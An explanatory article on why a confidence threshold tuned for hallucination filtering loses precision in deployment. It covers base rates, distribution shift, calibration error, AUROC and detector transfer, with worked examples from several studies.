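# Why one confidence threshold does not guarantee precision in deployment, and what tests of a claimed fall in hallucinations can show

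## What a confidence threshold does and what its precision depends on

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is an output that states something false or something its source does not support. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and many document tools, produce hallucinations in the same fluent prose as correct answers, so a reader cannot pick them out by tone. Checking every answer by hand costs too much at high volumes, so many organisations automate the first check. A program gives each answer a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. The organisation sets a cut-off for this score, called the governance threshold, or threshold for short. The system sends answers that score at or above the threshold to the user, and withholds the others or sends them to a person.

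An organisation usually chooses a confidence threshold by trying different cut-offs on examples whose answers people have already marked right or wrong (the tuning data). It keeps one at which, say, 90% of the released answers are correct, and then expects roughly 90% on the inputs users send (the deployment data). The actual share can be much lower even when the software has no fault, and a formula with three quantities shows why.

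### Scores and cut-offs in practice

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) use a confidence score between 0 and 1 and predict a hallucination whenever the score is below the threshold. They use "hallucination" to mean any nonfactual content.

The score can come from several sources. Token probability takes the least computation. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that it writes, and the score is the geometric mean or the lowest of these probabilities. Another method is to put the same question to the model again (fifteen more times in Bouchard and Chauhan's experiments) and score how closely the answers match. A second model can also grade the answer as correct, incorrect or uncertain, which Bouchard and Chauhan convert to 1, 0 and 0.5. Developers can also train a dedicated detector on examples with the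 hallucinations marked. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) also lists probes of the model's internal state and confidence that the model states in words.

What a threshold can do depends on the kind of score. With a grade that has only three possible values, thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9 have the same effect, since both let through only the answers graded 1. If a model makes the same mistake every time, with high probability on every token, both token probability and agreement give that mistake a high score. *Does the Ranking Hold?* cites empirical work on hallucinations with such high certainty that no confidence-based detector can catch them.

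vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate, a detection pipeline for live systems from a team at vLLM, an open-source project for running language models. A trained detector compares each token of an answer with the data that a tool call returned, and marks the token as unsupported if the detector's confidence reaches a default threshold of 0.8. A higher score therefore means that the token is more likely to be unsupported, the reverse of a score for confidence in an answer. Another model then examines the flagged passages, and the operator chooses whether to put a warning in the response headers or the text, block the response, or only log the result.

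CuratorKIT, a software library by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), filters synthetic training data, not live answers. A judge model reads each generated answer alongside its source passage and returns a grounding score between 0 and 1. By default, the library rejects samples that score below 0.7 and records the score with the reason for rejection. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the companion study that tests this filter, uses a cut-off of 0.8.

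### The precision formula

An accepted answer is one whose score passes the threshold. Coverage is the share of all questions whose answers are accepted, and precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the complement of precision, which is the error rate among the outputs that a gate lets through. The base error rate is the share of all answers that are wrong before any threshold is applied.

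Now take 1,000 answers and let *a* be the share of them that are correct, so that the base error rate is 1 − *a*. Let *t* be the share of the correct answers that the threshold accepts and *f* the share of the wrong answers that it accepts. There are 1,000·*a* correct answers, of which 1,000·*a*·*t* get through. There are 1,000·(1 − *a*) wrong ones, of which 1,000·(1 − *a*)·*f* get through. Adding the two and dividing by 1,000 gives the coverage; dividing the correct accepted answers by all accepted answers gives the precision:

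coverage = *a*·*t* + (1 − *a*)·*f*

precision = *a*·*t* / (*a*·*t* + (1 − *a*)·*f*)

A useful score makes *t* large and *f* small. Raising the threshold lowers both or leaves them unchanged, and precision rises when *f* falls faster than *t*. But the threshold does not affect *a*, which depends on the model and on how hard the questions are.

Suppose a threshold accepts 70% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones (*t* = 0.70, *f* = 0.30), and the same system is used on three populations of questions. All numbers in this table are invented.

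| Share of all answers correct (*a*) | Correct answers accepted, per 1,000 | Wrong answers accepted, per 1,000 | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 560 | 60 | 62% | 90% |
| 0.60 | 420 | 120 | 54% | 78% |
| 0.40 | 280 | 180 | 46% | 61% |

Every row uses the same score and threshold. Someone who tuned the threshold on the easy questions could accurately report 90% precision, but nearly four in ten of the answers released on the hardest questions would be wrong.

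The formula is easier to handle as odds. Dividing the correct accepted answers by the wrong ones gives

precision / (1 − precision) = [*a* / (1 − *a*)] × [*t* / *f*]

so the gate multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by a fixed factor, *t*/*f*, which is 7/3 in the example. At *a* = 0.80 the starting odds are 4 to 1 and the gate lifts them to about 9.3 to 1. At *a* = 0.40 they start at 2 to 3 and end at about 1.6 to 1. To get 90% precision there (odds of 9 to 1) the factor would have to be 13.5, and with *t* still at 0.70 that means cutting *f* from 0.30 to about 0.05.

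Medicine has long used this arithmetic for diagnostic tests. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats a test's sensitivity (the share of ill people it classifies correctly) and specificity (the share of healthy people it classifies correctly) as stable for practical purposes, but the share of positive results that are right rises when the disease is more common.

Bouchard and Chauhan's measurements show the effect with real models, if rather old ones. They took 1,000 questions from each of six benchmarks and computed the accuracy of Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro on the answers scoring above various cut-offs, which is precision under another name. At a cut-off of 0.6, the best agreement-based score reached 0.63 on NQ-Open, a set of open-ended factual questions where the model was right only 28% of the time without a gate. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems with a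 starting accuracy of 0.70, a token-probability score reached 0.85 at the same cut-off. It would be natural to conclude that the gate on SVAMP was the better one. The odds formula gives the opposite answer. On NQ-Open the odds rose from 0.39 to 1.70, a factor of about 4.4, and on SVAMP from 2.33 to 5.67, a factor of about 2.4. The NQ-Open gate separated right from wrong better and still ended with the lower precision, because it had so many more wrong answers to deal with. (The two gates use different scores, so this is not a clean comparison of one gate on two populations.)

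The meaning of a cut-off also depends on its scorer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested their grounding gate on 3,507 dialogue responses from the FaithDial benchmark, using judge models of different sizes. If "faithful to the source" is the correct class, as their discussion implies, a 14-billion-parameter judge let through 80.3% of the faithful responses with a precision of 35.7%. A 35-billion-parameter judge let through 64.2% with a precision of 58.8%. The share of responses that are faithful, *a*, is the same in both runs, so the formula implies that replacing the judge cut *f*, the share of unfaithful responses let through, by about 69%.

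### Two ways to misread an error rate

Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, adapt the finance industry's rules on model risk into a careful procedure for choosing a threshold. The steps are to establish how much error stakeholders will tolerate, collect labelled examples that resemble real use, choose a statistical method for setting the threshold, and check the result on examples held back from the tuning. They translate a tolerance of 5% hallucination into a 95% confidence level, and one method they suggest for reaching that level is to set the threshold where the false positive rate is 5%. Their false positives are bad outputs that pass, so this fixes *f* at 0.05. That limits the share of hallucinations that pass, but most stakeholders probably meant to limit the share of released answers that are hallucinations. With *t* = 0.70 (invented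 again), 1.8% of accepted answers would be wrong at *a* = 0.80, but 9.7% would be wrong at *a* = 0.40.

Another of their methods uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of a hallucination at each score. The calculation includes the base error rate, but it takes that rate from the tuning data, so it is only as current as those data.

The other common misreading concerns detectors that flag answers. Their natural measure is the precision of flags, the share of flagged answers that are in fact wrong, which moves in the opposite direction from the precision of accepted answers. In the table's first row, the gate holds back 380 answers per 1,000, of which 140 are wrong, so its precision of flags is 37%. In the last row it holds back 540, of which 420 are wrong, or 78%. The same gate therefore looks worse as a detector where its accepted answers are most reliable, and a vendor's figure for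 one kind of precision cannot be read as the other.

vLLM reports that HaluGate's token-level detector, used alone, misses nearly half of hallucinations and that a third of its flags are false alarms. The odds that a flag is right are thus 2 to 1. If unsupported tokens became rarer, so that the odds of meeting one halved, and the detector otherwise behaved as before, the odds for a flag would drop to 1 to 1 and half of all flags would be wrong.

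### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the population the tuning data was drawn from and the population the system is used on in deployment. González, Moreo and Sebastiani distinguish kinds of shift by what changes (*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, 2023), and each kind affects different terms of the formula.

Prior probability shift is a change in the base error rate alone. Correct answers look the same as before, and so do wrong ones, but their proportions change. Because the score depends only on how an answer looks, *t* and *f* stay the same and only *a* changes, as in the table above. The shift also disrupts calibration, the agreement between scores and how often answers are correct. *Shift Happens* (2021) describes a correction by Bayes' rule. In the invented example, an answer that had a 90% chance of being correct when *a* was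 0.80 has only a 60% chance at the same score when *a* is 0.40.

Priye and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment with software that sorts users' requests by intent. When they raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30% and kept the old threshold policy, precision fell to 0.753 against a target of 0.90. Reweighting the tuning data to match the new proportions raised precision to 0.935, but the system then accepted only 45.5% of requests. Such a shift is plausible, since the share of out-of-scope requests already varies within CLINC, the public dataset they used, from 6.25% in the evaluation pool to 18.18% in the official test set.

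A trained detector can carry over the base error rate of its training data. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) reports on a detector trained on PsiloQA, a question-answering set in which 96% of the training examples contain hallucinations. The detector predicted far too many hallucinations on question-answering data where they were rare. For a gate, that means a lower *t* and correct answers held back unnecessarily.

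Covariate shift is a change in the mix of questions users ask, while the chance of a correct answer to any given question stays the same. It usually changes all three terms, because each is an average over kinds of question. In an invented example, a system handles two kinds. On simple lookups it is right 90% of the time, and the threshold accepts 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. On questions that need several steps it is right half the time, and the threshold accepts 50% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. With 800 lookups and 200 multi-step questions, the threshold accepts 576 + 50 = 626 correct answers and 16 + 40 = 56 wrong ones, for a precision of 92%. With 200 lookups and 800 multi-step questions, it accepts 144 + 200 = 344 correct answers and 4 + 160 = 164 wrong ones, for a precision of 68%. Accuracy and acceptance rates are unchanged within each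 kind of question, but the overall share of answers that are correct (*a*) falls from 0.82 to 0.58, the share of correct answers accepted (*t*) falls from 0.76 to 0.59, and the share of wrong answers accepted (*f*) rises from 0.31 to 0.39. Correcting for *a* alone would have predicted a precision of 77%.

Medical researchers call the corresponding problem the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, report that a test developed where a disease is common typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity where the disease is rare. The textbook assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay fixed is therefore an approximation, and so is the assumption that *t* and *f* do. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026), which studies software that picks out names in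 financial text, concludes that anyone who sets a threshold to reach a target precision has to check the precision at that threshold on data from the domain where it will be used.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between the input and the right answer, and so between score and correctness. For example, a tax rate changes, but the model keeps giving last year's figure with the same confidence. If 56 of the 560 correct accepted answers in the first row of the table go out of date, the gate still accepts 620 answers, but only 504 are correct, and precision drops from 90% to 81%. In the formula, *f* rises from 0.30 to 0.45 because the new errors all have scores above the threshold, while *t* falls to 0.68 and *a* to 0.74.

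An operator without fresh labels has little evidence for telling these cases apart. Coverage can be measured without labels, and if only the base error rate has changed, the operator can use it to calculate *a* = (coverage − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). In the table's example, coverage falls to 46% and the formula correctly gives *a* = 0.40. For the reversed mix of lookups and multi-step questions, where coverage is 50.8%, the same formula gives 0.44 when the true value is 0.58. For the outdated answers it gives 0.80, the same value as before the change, because coverage has not moved. González and colleagues tested more sophisticated methods for estimating class shares from unlabelled data. They found that many methods that cope with a changed base rate fail under other shifts, and that none was robust to every kind of shift they simulated.

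New labels reveal a concept shift, but slowly. Priye and colleagues simulated one by turning a fraction of high-confidence correct outcomes into errors, and added a monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic. The monitor detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. With a 5% shift, retuning the threshold on fresh labels restored precision to 0.913 but roughly halved coverage. With a 10% shift, retuning found no threshold that met the target, so the gate accepted nothing.

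## A threshold chosen on Wikipedia questions and applied to other questions

Researchers can study how a threshold carries over to new questions in a controlled experiment, by training a model on one set of questions and testing it on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* and reported separate results for the accepted answers from each source.

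### The experiment

Kamath and colleagues trained BERT, a language model far smaller than current ones, on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. BERT answers by selecting a stretch of the passage, and it gives each candidate stretch a probability. They used the highest probability as the confidence score, and the model abstained when that score fell below a threshold. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched a reference answer.

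The unfamiliar questions came from five other datasets. NewsQA uses news articles, TriviaQA and SearchQA use snippets of web text, and HotpotQA and Natural Questions use Wikipedia, like SQuAD, but ask different kinds of questions. Each test combined 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one outside dataset. With no threshold, the model got 81% right on SQuAD, between 40% and 48% on four of the outside datasets, and 18% on SearchQA. Someone tuning a threshold for 80% precision on SQuAD alone would therefore have released every answer.

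A higher target on SQuAD would have led to a real cut-off, but the same score corresponded to different levels of accuracy on different questions. At a score of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% elsewhere. Its scores on SQuAD were lower than its accuracy partly because SQuAD lists several acceptable answers for its test questions and only one for its training questions. When Kamath and colleagues accepted just one answer, the SQuAD scores matched the model's accuracy well, but the scores on outside questions were still too high.

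They then used the test labels to find the cut-off at which 80% of the accepted answers in the mixed test set were correct, so the 80% holds by construction. At that cut-off, 92% of accepted answers to SQuAD questions were correct, compared with 58% of accepted answers to outside questions. At the stricter cut-off that gave 90% overall, the figures were 97% and 71%, and coverage fell from 48% to 21%.

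The overall 80% depends on the mix. If *w* is the share of accepted answers that come from outside SQuAD, then

precision = (1 − *w*) × 92.45% + *w* × 58.00%

In the experiment, *w*, the share of accepted answers that came from outside questions, was 0.38. The formula gives a precision of 75% at *w* = 0.50 and 68% (27.7% + 40.6%) at *w* = 0.70. The model answered 48.23% of the 8,000 questions, or about 3,858. Of these, 61.59% (2,376) came from SQuAD and the other 1,482 from outside, so the model answered 59% of the SQuAD questions and 37% of the outside questions. At those rates, *w* would reach 0.70 if about 79% of all incoming questions came from outside.

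This illustrates the mechanism and is not a forecast for any system. The formula does not fit the published figures exactly because they are averages over twenty pairings of datasets, each with its own cut-off. For example, the formula gives 79.2% for *w* = 0.3841, but the true figure is 80%.

The odds formula for precision, used with the same caution, gives a rough idea of why precision was so much lower on the outside sets. On SQuAD, the cut-off raised the odds of a correct answer from 4.25 to 12.2, a factor of 2.9. On the outside sets, where mean accuracy was 38.9%, it raised them from 0.64 to 1.38, a factor of 2.2. If the factor had been 2.9 there too, precision would have been about 65%. So about four-fifths of the drop from 92% to 58% comes from the higher base error rate, and the rest from the score separating right answers from wrong ones less well.

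### Expected calibration error

Before relying on a cut-off, a careful team will usually check calibration. The most common measure is the expected calibration error. It takes three steps: sort the answers into bins by score, find the gap between mean score and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers. With *n* answers in all and *n*ᵦ of them in bin *b*,

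expected calibration error = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *n*) × |accuracyᵦ − mean scoreᵦ|

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, for instance, use ten bins of equal width.

A low expected calibration error does not guarantee high precision among the answers released by a confidence threshold. In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 answers score below the threshold and are perfectly calibrated. The other 100 score above it and are released, with a mean score of 0.95, but only 80 of them are correct. The calibration error is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × |0.80 − 0.95| = 0.015. This is far lower than the values of 0.12 and 0.13 that *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes as within the range most calibration researchers would find respectable. Yet the precision of the released answers is 80%, not the 95% their scores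 implied.

The problem arises because only 10% of the answers are accepted, so they count for little in the expected calibration error. If the threshold lies on the edge of a bin, the gap between the mean score of the accepted answers and their precision can be as large as the expected calibration error divided by the coverage, which here is 0.015 / 0.10 = 0.15. At a coverage of 50%, the same error would allow a gap of at most 0.03. A low average error therefore limits the gap least when a strict threshold accepts few answers.

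Real models show the same pattern. On the proof tasks in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 both had an overall error of 0.12, but their worst bins were off by 0.5 and 0.75. The measure also leaves out the direction of the error. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds mean confidence minus accuracy, which is positive when a model is overconfident. The direction matters for a gate because underconfidence reduces coverage, while overconfidence reduces precision.

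More bins would not reveal errors that cancel inside a bin. In Kamath's figures, answers with a score of 0.6 were correct 80% of the time on SQuAD questions and 45% of the time on outside questions. If a bin held equal numbers of both, their joint accuracy would be (80% + 45%) / 2 = 62.5%. The score would look almost perfectly calibrated, although it was too low for SQuAD and too high for the outside questions.

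Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, found such a case within one subject. They studied a predictor of whether Qwen3-8B's answers were correct, after adjusting its scores to match accuracy within each topic. On computer-security questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, answers with predicted confidence between 70% and 80% had a mean confidence of 76.1% and an accuracy of 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% where the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, and 90.6% for the other 53 answers. The overall accuracy implies that the less accurate group had 34 answers, so both percentages are rough, but the difference is large. If users began to ask more questions that led the model to consider several plausible answers, precision in this range would fall towards 50% with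 no change in the scores.

### Ranking and calibration

Scores can be badly calibrated and still rank correct answers above wrong ones. The usual measure of how well they do this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Halving every score makes calibrated scores too low but doesn't change the AUROC. Conversely, scores are perfectly calibrated if every answer gets the same score, equal to the model's overall accuracy, but their AUROC is then 0.5.

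A gate needs both calibration and good ranking. If the scores are calibrated on the deployment data, precision equals the mean score of the accepted answers and so cannot be lower than the threshold. Ranking determines how many correct answers the gate can release at that precision. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, prove that any strictly increasing rescaling of the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged. They conclude that a ranking that holds up in a new domain is not evidence that the probabilities do too. If the scores have only shifted up or down, an operator can recover the old gate by moving the threshold, but needs labels from the new population to know where to move it.

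When questions come from different sources, miscalibration can also damage the ranking of answers by confidence. Kamath and colleagues found that the raw probability worked about as well as a more elaborate score when all the test questions came from one source, but less well when they mixed two. An answer to an outside question at 0.6 ranks above an answer to a SQuAD question at 0.55, though it is much less likely to be right. No single rescaling can fix this, because it would have to turn 0.6 into 0.80 for SQuAD questions and 0.45 for outside ones.

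AUROC also averages over the whole range of scores, while a strict threshold uses only one end of that range. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, counting any incorrect answer as a hallucination. One of their scores, semantic entropy, measures how much repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. It had an AUROC of 0.844 for a Qwen model on TriviaQA, but many answers, both correct and hallucinated, had a semantic entropy of zero, so no threshold could separate the correct ones from the hallucinated ones in that group.

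To evaluate each score, Phillips and colleagues therefore tuned thresholds on held-out examples to target hallucination rates between 5% and 30%, then measured the rate each threshold produced on test questions. For Ministral 8B on biomedical questions, thresholds on the entropy scores missed the strict targets by a wide margin. Adding a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal state to estimate whether the answer will be correct, brought the rates much closer to target. The probe was less reliable on the hardest benchmark, a set of open-ended medical questions, where combining it with semantic entropy did not consistently help.

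Raising the cut-off to improve precision can instead lower it. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states that raising the cut-off is guaranteed not to lower precision if and only if, for any two cut-offs, the answers that score between them are no more accurate than the answers above the higher one. Doku's tests used recommendation and hospital data, not language models. On film ratings split by date, a confidence score based on the number of past observations broke this condition as often as random abstention did.

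### Training the score on other outside questions

As a remedy, Kamath and colleagues tried adding a second model, called a calibrator, which uses the passage length, the answer length and the five highest probabilities to estimate whether BERT's answer is correct. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from one outside set, then tested it with a different outside set. This imitates the situation of a developer who can foresee some unfamiliar questions but not the ones users will ask.

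At 80% accuracy on the mixed test, the calibrator answered 56% of the questions, compared with 48% for the raw probability. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have reached 75%. A calibrator trained on SQuAD alone reached 54%, so the outside questions added only about 2 of the 8 percentage points gained.

The calibrator improved coverage much more than it improved the reliability of answers to outside questions. These answers fell from 38% to 32% of those accepted, but the share of them that were correct rose only from 58% to 60%. The calibrator accepted about 76% of SQuAD questions and 36% of outside ones. If 79% of incoming questions came from outside, the same arithmetic as before gives a precision of about 70%, only two points higher than with the raw probability.

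The calibrator's value also depended on which outside data the developer had. Training it on TriviaQA helped with SearchQA, and vice versa, since both use web snippets, but no other set helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps. When Kamath and colleagues used examples from the same outside set they were testing on, retraining BERT on them and using its raw probability worked better than a calibrator. They also tried a detector that only estimated whether a question came from SQuAD. At 80% accuracy its coverage was 38%, lower than with the original model's raw probability, because the detector also withheld answers to many outside questions that the model got right.

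Some of the remaining errors may be marking errors. In a sample of 100 confident TriviaQA answers marked wrong, 62 were valid alternatives or began or ended slightly differently from the reference answer. So the calibrator's precision on outside questions was probably better than 60%, at least on TriviaQA.

### Current language models

Today's chatbots are much more capable than BERT, and users can ask them how confident they are. Choi and colleagues asked recent models for an answer and a probability between 1 and 100 that it was correct. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult text questions, they found that Claude Sonnet 5 was the best calibrated, while several other models were strongly overconfident. On MMMU-Pro, which combines questions with images, all eight models they tested were overconfident on average. Claude Sonnet 5 had an expected calibration error of 0.108 there, and its mean confidence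 exceeded its accuracy by 10.1 points. The largest gap between confidence and accuracy for any model was 59.6 points. The two benchmarks differ in both format and subject, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of either.

*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) compared subjects within a single benchmark. It collected stated confidence from 33 models on 1,500 MMLU questions and computed the AUROC for six groups of subjects. The average was 0.750 for applied and professional subjects such as law and accounting, 0.662 for natural science and 0.655 for formal reasoning. This means a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about three times in four on applied questions and two times in three on formal ones. Difficulty does not simply explain the order, because the applied questions had the lowest mean accuracy of the six groups. One threshold for all subjects would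 therefore separate right answers from wrong ones less well in mathematics and science than in professional subjects.

These averages are a poor guide to any one model. When Cacioli split the questions at random into two halves, a model's profile across subjects in one half hardly resembled its profile in the other (the median correlation was 0.16). Capable models make so few mistakes that half of the 198 combinations of model and subject group contained 20 or fewer. He also corrected an earlier version of the study, in which the software had recorded a confidence of 50 whenever it could not find a number in the response. It did this for 980 of 1,500 responses from GPT-oss-120B. Removing these false values raised the model's AUROC from 0.530, close to chance, to 0.800.

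Unlike some other studies, *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026) found that ranking quality stayed stable across subjects. It compared five models on three question sets that call for increasingly specialised knowledge: TruthfulQA, MMLU and the medical set MedMCQA. The result supports reusing a confidence score on new subjects, but gives less support for reusing a threshold, because precision still falls if accuracy does.

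Calibration also tends to get worse on hard questions. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, overconfidence differed between question sets and grew with difficulty on a test with four graded levels. A fixed cut-off therefore accepts too many answers where the model is weakest. But *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which covers 15 models and 200 questions, found Claude Opus 4.6 underconfident on all four of its question types. The most accurate model in the benchmark was not the best calibrated, so an accuracy ranking is a poor guide to which models' confidence scores an operator can trust.

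A formula that corrects confidence scores in one subject may not work as well in another. Afrin and Shihab tested this with language models that judge whether another model's answer is correct. They fitted rescaling formulas in one of eight domains, among them arithmetic, summarisation and computer code, and applied them in another. A standard two-parameter formula fitted in the original domain had a harm rate of 0.34, compared with 0.09 for a one-parameter formula fitted on 16 labelled answers from the new domain. Each domain had only 40 questions and most of the judges were small models, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

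Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration in a new domain using only unlabelled data from it, unless we make assumptions about how that domain relates to the old one. For example, suppose the questions, answers and scores look identical in two domains, but accuracy is 25% in one and 75% in the other. Any method that works without labels must give both domains the same scores. The best compromise is a mean score of 50%, which is 25 points away from the accuracy in each domain.

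## A hallucination detector's threshold moved to other subjects and other models

Kamath's experiment used a threshold to choose which answers to release, whereas a hallucination detector usually flags answers that score above its cut-off. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) describes a common practice of training such detectors on general-knowledge questions and presenting them as general-purpose tools. For this to be justified, the detector and its cut-off must also work on subjects where hallucinations may be far more or less common.

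### The HalluScan transfer test

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors on answers from four small open models (1.5 to 3 billion parameters). The questions came from three benchmarks, which Cherif treats as three domains. The "scientific" questions are from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The "open-domain" questions are from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and the "commonsense" questions are from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice test of school science. Each domain had 50 questions, so the four models gave 200 answers per domain. A program compared each answer with the benchmark's reference answers and counted a mismatch as a hallucination. By that definition, 93% of the scientific answers (186 of 200), 74% of the open-domain answers, and 2.5% of the commonsense answers (5 of 200) were hallucinations.

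Two detectors compare five repeated answers: self-consistency, which measures how well they agree, and semantic entropy. In self-evaluation, the model rates its own claims from 1 to 10. The other three detectors use a second model. One uses it as a judge, one uses it to test whether the evidence implies the claims, and one looks up the evidence before running that test. Most of the six detectors ranked answers poorly. Over all 600 answers, self-evaluation had the highest AUROC, at 0.688, and the detector that looks up evidence had the lowest, at 0.454, which is worse than chance. Three detectors had originally given higher scores to correct answers than to hallucinations, so Cherif reversed their scores before the comparison, a correction that requires labelled answers.

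For the transfer test, Cherif tuned each threshold to give the highest F1 in one domain and then applied it to the others. F1 combines the precision of flags, *P*, with recall, *R*, the share of hallucinations that the detector flags:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. The table gives Cherif's results, averaged over the six detectors. The last row shows the score of a program that flags every answer. Its recall is 1 and its precision is the hallucination rate *h*, so its F1 is 2*h* / (1 + *h*).

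| Source of the threshold | F1 on commonsense (2.5% hallucinated) | F1 on open-domain (74%) | F1 on scientific (93%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Open-domain | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Scientific | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None (flag every answer) | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

In the two domains with high hallucination rates, flagging everything scores higher (last row) than the 0.82 and 0.85 obtained by moving thresholds between them. Those scores are therefore not evidence that thresholds transfer well, and on the third domain the thresholds seem to fail. Cherif also concludes that the results depend mainly on class frequency rather than on any difference between detectors.

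Tuning for F1 makes this likely. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that if a score is the same for every example, and so carries no information, the threshold with the highest expected F1 is the one that flags everything. F1 is then close to 1 where positives are common and close to 0 where they are rare. Several of Cherif's detectors came near this case, with almost the same score for every answer. (The 0.85 on the scientific domain is odd even so. A threshold tuned there should not score far below 0.96, because flagging everything was one of the options, and the paper gives no reason for the shortfall.)

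Thresholds tuned on the commonsense answers instead flagged too few of the scientific answers, with an F1 of 0.39. If 93% of those flags were right, as would be expected from flagging at random, the thresholds caught about a quarter of the hallucinations.

### Why most flags are false when hallucinations are rare

The precision formula for accepted answers has a counterpart for flags. Let *h* be the base error rate, *d* the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, and *r* its false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers that it flags by mistake. In the earlier notation, *h* = 1 − *a*, *d* = 1 − *f* and *r* = 1 − *t*. Then

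precision of flags = *h*·*d* / (*h*·*d* + (1 − *h*)·*r*)

or, as odds,

precision of flags / (1 − precision of flags) = [*h* / (1 − *h*)] × [*d* / *r*]

Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and flags 10% of correct answers. On Cherif's scientific answers, it would flag about 149 of the 186 hallucinations and 1 or 2 of the 14 correct answers, so 99% of its flags would be right. On the commonsense answers, it would flag 4 of the 5 hallucinations and about 20 of the 195 correct answers, so only 17% of its flags would be right. The detector separates hallucinations from correct answers equally well in both domains, but the starting odds of a hallucination differ by a factor of more than 500, from 13 to 1 in favour to 39 to 1 against.

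The invented detector is good. If its scores follow bell curves, those two rates correspond to an AUROC of about 0.93, the same as self-consistency reached on the commonsense answers.

Tools that check references for fabricated citations show the same effect with measured rates. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested such tools on bibliography entries with made-up or inaccurate details. GPT-5.1, working without external tools, caught 83.7% of the hallucinated entries and wrongly flagged 41.1% of the valid ones. In the test set, where 54% of entries were hallucinated, its flags therefore had a precision of 71%. If 2% of entries are hallucinated, the same two rates give a precision of 0.0167 / (0.0167 + 0.4028), or 4%. A low rate of hallucinated entries is realistic for published papers. The company GPTZero checked 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning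 conference, and found fabricated citations in 53 of them, about 1.1%.

When hallucinations are this rare, a low false-alarm rate matters more than a high catch rate. In the same test, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught only 47.6% of hallucinated entries but wrongly flagged only 5.0% of valid ones, so at a base rate of 2% about 16% of its flags would be right. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% but wrongly flagged 15.4%, so about 11% of its flags would be right. The best system uses a rule-based checker and passes only the uncertain entries to a language model. About 35% of its flags would be right, but Kim and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound because they developed the checker alongside the benchmark.

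In *HalluPeer*, Lin, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on real documents, with hallucinations at their natural rate. They trained a detector on peer reviews into which they had inserted claims that the reviewed paper contradicted or did not support. They then ran it on 1,161 authentic reviews, 20 of which contained hallucinations. The detector caught all 20, but it flagged 272 reviews in total, so about 7% of its flags were right. It falsely flagged 252 of the 1,141 reviews without hallucinations, or 22%. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, 82% of flags would be right in a test set where half the reviews contained a hallucination.

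### What five hallucinations can establish

The commonsense rate is based on five hallucinations in 200 answers. If the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would be about 1.1% to 5.7%. But they come from only 50 questions, each answered by four models, and models often get the same question wrong, so the answers carry less information than 200 independent ones would.

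The domain average of 2.5% also combines models with different rates. All five hallucinations came from SmolLM2-1.7B, which had a rate of 10% (5 of 50), while the other three models had none. A company using SmolLM2 would face hallucinations at four times the average rate, and one using another model might see almost none.

The high rate is also uncertain because the base error rate on these questions clearly depends a great deal on the grader. Cherif's four models, which included Qwen2.5-3B, gave only 14 correct scientific answers in total, so Qwen2.5-3B got at most 14 of 50 right, or 28%. *Does the Ranking Hold?* tested a compressed version of the same model on TruthfulQA with a different automatic grader, based on word overlap, which marked 59.5% of its answers correct, though the paper itself rejects that figure as implausibly high.

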